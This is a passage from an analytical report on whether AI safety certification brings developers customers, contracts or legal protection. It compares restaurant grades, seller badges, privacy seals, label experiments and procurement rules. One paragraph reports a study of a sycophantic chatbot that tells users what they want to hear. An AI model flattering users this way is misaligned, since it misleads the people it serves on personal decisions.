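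The restaurant market as a whole also seems to have grown, whereas the use of AI did not grow in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. Restaurant prices in the area fell relative to those elsewhere while average revenue rose, so restaurants must have sold more meals. But the 5.7% may overstate the lasting gain. Some of it could have come from restaurants that had no card yet, and none of those would have been left once the county finished its inspections.

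Some cities within the county let restaurants choose whether to display their cards. An A raised revenue by only 3.3% in those cities, and restaurants with lower grades did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports had led residents to think the cards were compulsory everywhere, so customers who saw no card assumed that the inspector had not yet come. A restaurant with a B could hide its card and be mistaken for one with an A. Uncertified AI developers may benefit from the same confusion.

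Inspectors also became more lenient once the grades mattered. The number of restaurants scoring exactly 90 jumped, which Jin and Leslie attribute mainly to inspectors overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, later found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

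The best-known result of Jin and Leslie's study, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, is in dispute. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall held up relative to the rest of California, but found that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They argued that this could be because the rule had also affected neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) challenged this in a further response.

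Firestone and Hedberg found that New York City's rate of salmonella infection fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced letter grades (Food Safety News, *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City*, 2018). This offers some support for grading, but other changes in the city could have contributed to the fall. The dispute over illness doesn't affect Jin and Leslie's revenue figures, so the evidence that restaurants profited from good grades is stronger than the evidence that their customers became safer.

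### Seller badges and security labels

On eBay, sellers who meet set standards can earn a "top rated seller" badge. In *Market structure, reputation, and the value of quality certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015) compared near-identical listings on eBay's British site from sellers with and without the badge. Because the listings were so alike, product differences can explain little of the difference in demand. But a seller may lose the badge because its service has got worse, which could put buyers off directly, so the comparison is not quite an experiment.

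eBay's badge increased demand, especially in more competitive markets and in categories where few other sellers had it. Elfenbein and colleagues also found a larger effect for sellers with short track records. This fits the prediction that an outside grade is worth most to a seller whom buyers don't yet trust, and it is probably the most encouraging result for a little-known AI developer. But the advantage shrinks as rivals qualify. Because the badge depends on past performance, a good seller who has just started cannot get one and has to compete against sellers who can.

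Security labels on connected devices, such as smart speakers and cameras, are closer to AI safety, because buyers cannot see how well a device would resist an attack. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) assigned the labels themselves, which removes self-selection. They recruited 180 people online and gave them a financial reason to choose as they would with their own money. In one choice, described in Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), participants could have $15 off a smart speaker with automatic security updates or $35 off one with none. Participants were willing to pay up to 50% more for a device with a reassuring label than for one with no label. A manufacturer cannot infer from this premium what it could charge once every device had a label.

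In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between devices that differed in label, functionality and price. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label, unless the label implied weak security. In general they would pay most for premium functionality, but with two of the labels tested they would pay as much for security. This comes closest to a choice between a safer AI model and a more capable one, and how much people would pay for security depended on the label's design. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay in a shop.

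### When the certifier is lax

A seller can also profit from a certificate that misleads its customers. TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings of about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. The paper made the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a stricter privacy seal.

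| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among all other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

In Edelman's data, 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. This is adverse selection, in which the worst sellers are the most eager to join. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Self-selection can therefore work in either direction, since ISO 9001 attracted firms that were already doing well and TRUSTe disproportionately attracted untrustworthy sites.

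Edelman blames weak checks. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and by one count it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It also earned fees only from sites it certified. The problem seems to have grown over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

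TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes before being certified. Of four certified sites that Edelman had singled out, two were no longer in the programme and TRUSTe had listed a third by mistake. TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. Edelman discloses that he sits on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

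TRUSTe's objection to the measure was reasonable, because SiteAdvisor marked sites down for spyware and heavy junk mail, which the seal's rules did not restrict. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of an honest business. A buyer who takes ISO/IEC 42001 as proof that a model is safe makes a similar mistake.

The seal may still have helped the sites that displayed it. Edelman notes that a site can measure the effect by showing the seal to some visitors and not others, and that hundreds of firms kept renewing their seals. In related research on price-comparison websites, merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. A worthless certificate can stay in use as long as enough buyers are naive or slow to learn.

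BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business-run body that handles consumer complaints, and to have a satisfactory record. Its better result is based on only three untrustworthy sites, and none of Edelman's estimates for it is statistically significant. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. A certifier that checks carefully may struggle to certify enough firms for buyers to notice its mark.

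### How far AI resembles these markets

Restaurant customers and eBay buyers saw the mark while they were choosing, whereas AI certificates mostly appear in press releases and on compliance pages. CDEI notes that some sustainability schemes failed because consumers did not recognise them. Los Angeles also graded its restaurants, so customers could compare those that had a card. The county's average score rose from about 75 to 90 in three years, yet restaurants still benefited from an A, partly because customers could see which others had a B. A pass-or-fail AI certificate cannot show customers how certified developers compare with each other.

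Many of the largest AI companies are already certified to ISO/IEC 42001, so the standard has begun to resemble ISO 9001 in its later years. A newer product certificate is more like the badge in an eBay category where few sellers have one, so it offers more to the first developers that get it.

Most AI certifiers depend on fees from applicants, as TRUSTe did. A developer that wants to export also faces the problem that foreign buyers may not respect its certifier. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (2018) notes that even an ISO 9000 certificate works as a signal only if the certifier has a good reputation. For this reason, national accreditation bodies have agreed to recognise one another's work.

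AI buyers may also want different things from a certificate. One may care most about leaked customer data and another about wrong medical advice. Leslie warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that grades might work less well for health insurers than for restaurants, because nearly every diner wants a clean kitchen, while some insurance customers want the cheapest care and others the best. Insurers might also change their behaviour to get a good grade even where the criteria did not suit them. A developer can likewise train a model to meet the published criteria while neglecting other risks.

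AI models change much faster than most of these products. Los Angeles inspected restaurants about twice a year, and a kitchen usually stayed the same between visits, but an AI developer may replace its model in that time. CDEI found the same problem in cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates tend to go out of date sooner, and it recommends continual monitoring.

The hardest difference to overcome is that serious harm is rare. An eBay buyer knows within days if a parcel is late. Ho and colleagues found that a small number of outbreaks caused the vast majority of hospital admissions for food-borne illness, so even improved methods could have missed a substantial effect of grading. The problem may be worse for AI. Suppose 100 companies use a certified model that gives each a 0.1% chance of a serious incident in a year, and another 100 use an uncertified model with a 0.5% chance. The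 certified model is five times safer, but if incidents are independent, there is about a 55% chance that neither group has one all year. Buyers could take many years to discover whether the certificate indicated greater safety, and a lax certifier could keep selling it in the meantime.

When failures are rare, a developer's incident record depends heavily on luck, which makes it a poor basis for a certificate. eBay faced a milder version of this problem when it redesigned its badge in 2016. Hui, Jin and Liu explain in *Designing Quality Certificates* that outcomes such as customer ratings are a better guide to the experience buyers can expect, but they depend partly on luck, which can discourage sellers from making an effort. eBay removed most customer reports from its criteria and added direct measures of what sellers do. Because luck matters far more for AI incidents, an AI certifier has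 to rely mainly on its own tests and on the developer's precautions.

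## Do companies and consumers pay for certified AI safety?

Researchers have begun to test AI labels directly, usually by showing people an imaginary AI system with or without a label. Because they decide at random who sees the label, they avoid the self-selection that complicates studies of ISO 9001. But most of these experiments measure trust or intentions, and people who say they would use a product may not buy it.

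### Labels and trust

In an early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness and ease worries about privacy. Participants wanted labels more for high-stakes uses of AI, such as hiring, than for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, followed this up with three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that screens applicants with an AI system called MyJob, then rated their intention to use such systems on a scale from 1 to 7. Among 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, a certification label raised the average rating by 1.1 points. Among another 232, a simple label raised it by 2.2 points and a label listing seven principles of trustworthy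 AI by 2.5.

The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated two systems that did different jobs. Half the participants saw the detailed label on the first system and no label on the second, while the other half saw no label on either. The table shows the average intention to use each system.

| Group | First system | Second system |
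|---|---|---|
| Label on the first system only | 4.04 | 3.03 |
| No label on either | 3.40 | 3.32 |

The label raised intentions to use the labelled system by 0.64 points, about a quarter of its effect in the previous experiment, and lowered intentions to use the unlabelled system by 0.29 points. A certified developer might therefore gain partly because its uncertified rivals look worse, but it would lose that part of the gain once they were certified too.

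De Almeida and colleagues told participants when a system had not received a certificate, but real sellers rarely draw attention to a missing one. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated a smart fridge and a voice assistant, first with no information about data security and then with labels showing a low, intermediate or high level. They trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate label. Customers may give a frontier developer with no certificate the same benefit of the doubt, as diners in Los Angeles gave restaurants that hid their grade cards.

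Not every experiment finds that labels work. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest any part of it. The adviser was either a human or one of three versions of an AI system: one with no quality assurance, one certified by the German testing organisation TÜV, and one mathematically proven to work correctly.

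| Adviser | Average amount entrusted |
|---|---|
| AI, no quality assurance | €51,673 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | €56,020 |
| Human | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant, and participants did not trust the certified one more than the one with no assurance. But a useful effect is still possible, because each group had only about 130 people and their answers varied widely. The TÜV certificate could plausibly have done anything from lowering the amount invested by about €5,000 to raising it by about €10,000.

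Differences in how the studies described certification may explain some of their disagreement. de Almeida and colleagues told participants that experts had verified the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues described the TÜV certificate as proof that the system met standards and followed suitable processes, but added that this did not ensure that it worked correctly. An honest description of ISO/IEC 42001 would be similar. If the caveat removed the effect, a management-system certificate may impress only buyers who misunderstand what it certifies.

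The issuer matters too. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuer. An exporter whose certifier is unknown abroad may therefore gain little from its certificate.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a theory that labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and do little for very trustworthy or very untrustworthy ones. If that is right, a label could help a respectable but little-known developer. The theory was proposed to explain mixed results and still needs to be tested directly.

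Labeling AI "trustworthy" has little effect by itself. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read about trustworthy AI expected it to be easier to use and thought it more benevolent, but their judgments of specific driving scenarios did not differ significantly from the other group's.

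Customers also learn from using a product. When Tausch and colleagues told participants how their investment had turned out, the result affected trust much more than the adviser's certificate had. In another experiment, summarised by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, an unreliable system lost more trust if it was certified, because the certificate had raised expectations.

Even an explicit warning may drive away few users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some saw a label disclosing this, which made them slightly less likely to say they would return (by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations) and did little to reduce the chatbot's influence on them. If disclosing a defect has so little effect, a capable model probably won't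 lose many consumers by lacking a safety certificate.

### What people would pay

Few experiments give people a financial reason to choose carefully, but Erlei and colleagues paid participants £0.10 for each correct answer in a simulated market that included low-quality AI systems, or "lemons". Scores that were sometimes misleading did not make participants use AI more, but full information did. When nine systems in ten were lemons, participants who could always identify the good one delegated 58% of their decisions, compared with about a third in the other groups. A certificate might therefore bring in hesitant customers, but perhaps only if it is almost never wrong.

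Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated how much consumers would pay for privacy features, which are related to safety. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each chose six times between two hypothetical subscriptions and could decline both. The subscriptions differed in price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content.

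Participants valued avoiding human review of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97. They valued avoiding human review at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks and at $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive. This supports the idea that people will pay more for protection when more is at stake.

In the British experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, by contrast, the label had about the same effect on high-stakes uses, such as job applications, as on music recommendations. The results may differ because Zou took the tasks from participants' own use of AI, while the British participants only imagined applying for a job.

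These prices are for the features themselves, which participants could assume they would get. A certificate only makes customers more confident that a developer will keep its promise to provide a feature, so its value is roughly the value of the feature multiplied by the rise in confidence. Suppose a customer is 70% confident that nobody will read their conversations, and a certificate raises that to 95%. If the feature is worth $11.20 a month, the certificate is worth $2.80 a month, which may not make up for a noticeably weaker model. If the customer was already 90% sure that a famous company would keep its promise, the certificate is worth only $0.56 a month.

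The choices were hypothetical, and people's behaviour suggests they are less willing to pay for privacy. More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Participants' knowledge of this predicted protective behaviour better than their concern did, so some people might pay for privacy if they knew more about how their conversations are used. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta), a separate experiment with 1,989 Americans, also found that privacy affected demand, and that making a service free raised interest sharply.

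A certificate that increases trust may attract customers without letting developers charge more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) analysed about 2,400 people's answers on what they would pay for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. People with more trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay something, with an odds ratio of 1.45 for a one-off payment and 1.52 for a monthly one. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 50% chance of paying to 60%. But among those who would pay, trust did not significantly predict how much. These are correlations, and people who like AI may both trust it and want to buy it.

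Only Pfeuffer directly asked participants how much more they would pay for a better label. They accepted larger price increases when the two products' data-security levels were further apart. But the products were otherwise the same, so nobody had to give up capability to get security. No participants in any of these experiments had to choose between a weaker certified model and a stronger uncertified one at realistic prices, which is the choice that matters most to a trailing developer.

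### What people use

Use of AI assistants is highly concentrated. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of the users Zou surveyed, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%. People who haven't used the two leading assistants are also more likely to trust them. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it, 54% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most. The equivalent figures were 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude. Among people who used Claude, the figure was 76%.

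This could mean that using Claude builds trust, or that people who trust it are more likely to use it. If use builds trust, a lesser-known developer's main problem is getting people to try its product. A certificate might help with that, and a free trial might help more.

A trailing developer can win customers without fully replacing the leader. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 388 active users, 82% used two or more assistants. Zou used a stricter test and found that about 43% of users had different main assistants for different tasks. A customer could therefore keep ChatGPT for most things and use a certified model for sensitive ones. But complaints in *Beyond Benchmarks* centred on hallucination, when a model makes things up, and on content moderation. A certificate for accuracy might appeal to these customers, while one for strict safeguards could deter some of them.

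### Cheap Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful test of whether customers value safety, because their developers have competed on price and openness more than on safety. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, one of these developers, less capable than leading American models and much easier to manipulate into following malicious instructions. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown rapidly that year.

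Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, says cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding American labs' commercial edge. Many customers evidently accept a model with a poor official safety evaluation if it is cheap and good enough. For a trailing developer, low prices look like a better-proven way to win business than safety.

DeepSeek has been less popular with American consumers. In Zou's survey, conducted nine months after the government's evaluation, 9.7% of AI users had used DeepSeek in the past month, but 0.6% relied on it as their main assistant. Safety concerns may partly explain this, but fewer than half of users had heard of DeepSeek, and Perplexity, an American rival, did no better. The survey also excludes companies that run a downloaded model on their own computers. These companies can add their own safeguards and keep their data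 in-house, which removes some of the risks that a certificate would address.

The test has two limits. The US government openly promotes American AI, so foreign buyers may discount its evaluations of Chinese competitors. The advocates' argument also concerns cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals, which could be avoiding Chinese models even as total downloads grow.

### Anthropic and Character.AI

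People who think safety attracts customers often point to Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

Anthropic's reputation for safety may well have helped it attract customers. Zou found that 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. But Anthropic is a frontier developer, so its customers get a highly capable model as well as a reassuring brand. The pattern of use suggests that capability matters a great deal. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 7% of users overall, and people can often see for themselves whether code works. If a reputation for safety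 were the main attraction, Claude would probably do best in sensitive uses such as companionship, but its share there was significantly lower than in coding.

Zou surveyed individuals, and companies may choose differently. Even so, certification is unlikely to explain Anthropic's growth relative to its largest competitors, since Google Cloud and AWS held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before it did. At most, Anthropic's success shows that a developer can have a reputation for safety and grow rapidly. It doesn't show that customers would choose a weaker model for its safety, which is the evidence a trailing developer would need.

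Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, is a cautionary example for developers whose products may harm users. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform.

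Lawsuits may not have been the only cause, but the case shows how much a developer can lose when people blame its product for serious harm, which is a reason to make products safer. The case doesn't show whether a certificate would have brought Character.AI more customers, and a certificate that left the product unchanged would not have prevented the harm.

### Business buyers, investors and insurers

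Companies have more reason than consumers to ask for certificates, since they may have to justify their choice of supplier to regulators or their own customers. Some of the best evidence on company demand comes from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by DSIT, the British government's technology department. The report drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews with senior managers, and an economic analysis. It found that demand for AI assurance was strongest in industries that are sensitive to risk and already used to such checks, including financial services and pharmaceuticals.

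Many business leaders knew little about the tests most relevant to model safety, however. The table shows how many were familiar with each method.

| Method | Familiar |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model card | 37% |
| Red teaming | 35% |

Conformity assessment means checking a product or organisation against a standard, and red teaming means having testers try to make a system misbehave. A developer that advertised its red-teaming results in 2024 would have had to explain the term to most of these leaders. A simple certificate doesn't require that explanation, but a buyer who does not understand the underlying test cannot easily tell a strict certificate from a lax one.

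DSIT estimated that possible spending on AI assurance in Britain exceeded the market's current turnover by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The estimate covers consulting, training and software tools as well as testing, so it doesn't measure unmet demand for certified models alone. Most users of assurance wanted to protect their reputations. Buyers with that motive may care more about having a recognised certificate than about how much safer the product is.

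DSIT also held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks, and wanted more detail only for high-risk uses. A trailing developer can get certified more easily than it can build a familiar brand, but its better-known competitors can get certified too.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to be more financially successful. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A certificate could help investors assess those risks and make it easier for a small developer to raise money. But the survey is small, and investors who say a practice is good for business may not pay more for a company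 that follows it.

Insurers could provide better evidence because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. Suppose an insurer covers a $1 million loss and believes certification cuts the yearly chance of that loss from 5% to 1%. The expected yearly payout falls from $50,000 to $10,000, so the insurer could charge up to $40,000 less without losing money on average.

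Such discounts would be strong evidence that certification reduces risk if they came from an insurer that did not also profit from the certificate. But serious AI incidents are rare, so insurers have few past claims to use in calculating the right discount.

Consumer surveys paid for by sellers deserve less weight. In one commissioned by Usercentrics and reported in Bernama's *Usercentrics* (2026), 52% of consumers said they would pay more, by 7% on average, for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data. In Germany, 73% said so, with an average premium of 9%. Respondents didn't have to spend any money to say this, and far fewer of Zou's participants had ever paid for better privacy.

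Certifiers and their clients make the most confident claims about the commercial value of certification. Biometric Update's *Certification becoming trust signal for procurement and market positioning* (2026) reports on a workshop held by Kantara, which certifies digital identity services. Renee Hunter is treasurer of Kantara's board and chief legal officer of Proof, a company that uses Kantara's certification. She said a certificate removes a particular objection during a sale. Another speaker said some buyers now require one before considering a bid.

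Both speakers had an interest in promoting certification, and digital identity is a different market from AI models. But their account is plausible and fits the older evidence on ISO 9001. They describe certification as a way to gain access to a market, not as an advantage over other certified bidders.

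## What do governments give to certified developers?

A government can make a certificate more valuable than customer demand alone would. It can favour certified developers when it buys AI, as South Korea does, protect them from some lawsuits, or ban the sale of uncertified products. A purchasing preference can win a developer contracts that would otherwise have gone to a rival. Legal protection lowers a developer's costs but does not directly bring in customers. A sales ban removes uncertified rivals, but certification then does not distinguish the remaining sellers from one another, because they all have it.

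### What US agencies ask AI vendors to prove

The main federal rule for buying language models concerns political neutrality, not safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy, requires every new contract for a language model to specify that the model be truthful and ideologically neutral (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rule to them where they can.

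Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar document, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the two principles. Model cards usually cover known risks, so buyers get some safety information, but OMB doesn't ask for an outside check. Lawfare criticised the rule for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable.

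An agency that wants more can ask about red teaming, but OMB's guidance mentions it as a way to find bias, not dangerous behaviour. The agency can also ask which parts of a model's training took place abroad and what the developer changed to comply with another government's regulations. A European developer that had adapted its model to the EU's AI Act might therefore have to disclose this in an American tender, where it may not help the bid.

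A footnote in OMB's rule allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures when comparing offers, as long as the call for bids lists the relevant factors. An agency could use this to give credit for a good independent evaluation, but it doesn't have to. The rule expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

An earlier OMB memo, from April 2025, deals more directly with safety. According to the OECD, it calls for regular risk assessments and minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact" AI, alongside rules on privacy, data ownership and dependence on a single vendor. A vendor with thorough test results could make this work easier for an agency. That may help the vendor win a contract, but it is not a formal preference.

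The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has been writing its own AI clause. The first draft, from March 2026, would have weakened vendors' control over how the government used their products. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including vendors' safety policies. The draft would also have been hard on small sellers. For example, a company with 200 employees selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to vouch for its AI supplier's compliance, even if it had bought access on standard terms it could not negotiate.

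GSA retreated from much of this in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a revised draft that limited the government's licence to the purposes in the contract, barred vendors from training models on government data, and kept the neutrality requirement. The revised draft also replaced the ban on foreign AI systems with an instruction to contractors to "maximize" their use of models that American companies develop and run, free of foreign control. Crowell & Moring's summary mentions no credit for a safety certificate.

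Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others were still objecting in August to the neutrality principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA issued the clause at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. According to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, the clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had asked for.

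A trailing developer from outside the United States gets little from these rules. A safety certificate gives it no fixed advantage, and the June draft would have counted its nationality against it. Leading American developers promised the White House in September that they would undergo outside audits, but that commitment is voluntary and doesn't earn them points in a tender.

### What happened when agencies required a security certificate

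The federal government requires something close to a certificate for the security of cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, began in 2011 so that vendors wouldn't have to repeat the same security review for every agency. It assesses how well a service protects government data rather than whether an AI model gives dangerous advice or resists misuse, but it shows what can happen to small vendors when public buyers insist on independent proof.

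On the traditional route, a vendor works out whether its service needs low, moderate or high security, then documents how it meets the controls for that level. An accredited assessor, usually paid by the vendor, tests those controls. A federal agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment, and the vendor keeps reporting on its security.

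This often costs a vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, and can easily take a year. If it costs $1 million and the vendor keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, the vendor needs $5 million in extra federal sales to recover the cost. A large cloud company can expect that much from a single agency, while a start-up may not be sure of any federal sales. Vendors also needed an agency to sponsor their application, and agencies had little reason to sponsor a product they were not already planning to buy.

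Autonomic Resources, a small cloud provider in North Carolina, received the first FedRAMP authorisation in December 2012. Amazon's cloud business, the eventual market leader, followed about five months later, in May 2013. A larger contractor, CSC, bought Autonomic Resources around the end of 2014. The authorisation may well have made the company more attractive to a buyer, which would have benefited its owners, but it did not keep larger competitors out for long.

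FedRAMP helped some small vendors and shut out others. An authorised vendor could sell to agencies that unauthorised rivals could not easily serve, and one authorisation could give it access to many agencies. Vendors that could not find a sponsor or pay for the assessment had to stay out of this market or sell through another company. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster route, 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and doesn't require a sponsor.

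Small AI developers can also reach federal customers through another company's cloud. Microsoft and Amazon offer language models inside government clouds that already have FedRAMP authorisation, so the model's developer does not have to build and authorise a separate cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached federal customers this way. A trailing developer could do the same, but only if a cloud company chose to offer its model, and that company would probably offer the leaders' models too.

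### Public buyers in Britain and the European Union

Britain's established certificate is also for cybersecurity. Since 2014 the government has required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for some central government contracts, such as those involving sensitive personal information. It has published guidance on buying AI responsibly but has no equivalent general requirement for AI safety certification. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies choose the "most advantageous" tender, not simply the cheapest, so they can give weight to safety where it is relevant to the contract.

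EU law is more explicit about certificates. Under a 2014 directive, public buyers can ask for a particular label if its criteria are objective and relate to what they are buying, but they must also accept equivalent labels. This makes it hard to use a national safety mark to protect domestic developers, because a foreign competitor entitled to bid can offer equivalent proof. Experts working with the European Commission have also drafted model contract terms for AI, including a version for high-risk systems, but public bodies do not have to use them.

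Whether a preference for certified developers changes who wins a contract depends partly on its size. Suppose a city scores bids for an AI service out of 100, and two developers charge the same price. The leader's better model earns 84 points and the trailing developer's earns 78. If only the trailing developer is certified, a five-point bonus would leave it one point short, while a ten-point bonus would let it win by four. If the leader gets certified too, both receive the bonus and the leader wins by six. If the trailing developer's model is safer, the city could keep the bonuses from cancelling out by scoring safety test results instead of giving the same bonus to everyone who passes.

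### When a safety commitment cost a public customer

Governments do not always welcome a supplier's safety commitments. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The department later wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

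Talks broke down in February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the department would treat the company as a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic went to court, and the first rulings conflicted. Soon afterwards, GSA released its draft clause, which includes a licence for any lawful purpose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the clause as following the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

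Anthropic clearly lost a public customer over its safety commitments, but the dispute was not about certification. Certification covers how a product behaves or how its maker works, whereas Anthropic's limits restricted what the buyer could do with the product. A defence ministry could want a thoroughly tested model and still object to a private company restricting its operations. OpenAI also said that its agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so the disagreement was partly about who should set and enforce the limits.

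Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth only a tiny fraction of its revenue. A small developer that made most of its sales to its own government would be in a much weaker position. If it advertised strict limits on use to win cautious customers, it could lose the government's business.

### Protection from lawsuits

Some American reformers want the state to give certified developers an advantage in court. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) set out an influential version of this proposal. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI.

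Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety and security standards, and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that lets injured people claim damages. If a criminal used a certified model to write malware, for example, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer.

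The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. Consumer-protection and civil-rights laws would still apply. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage.

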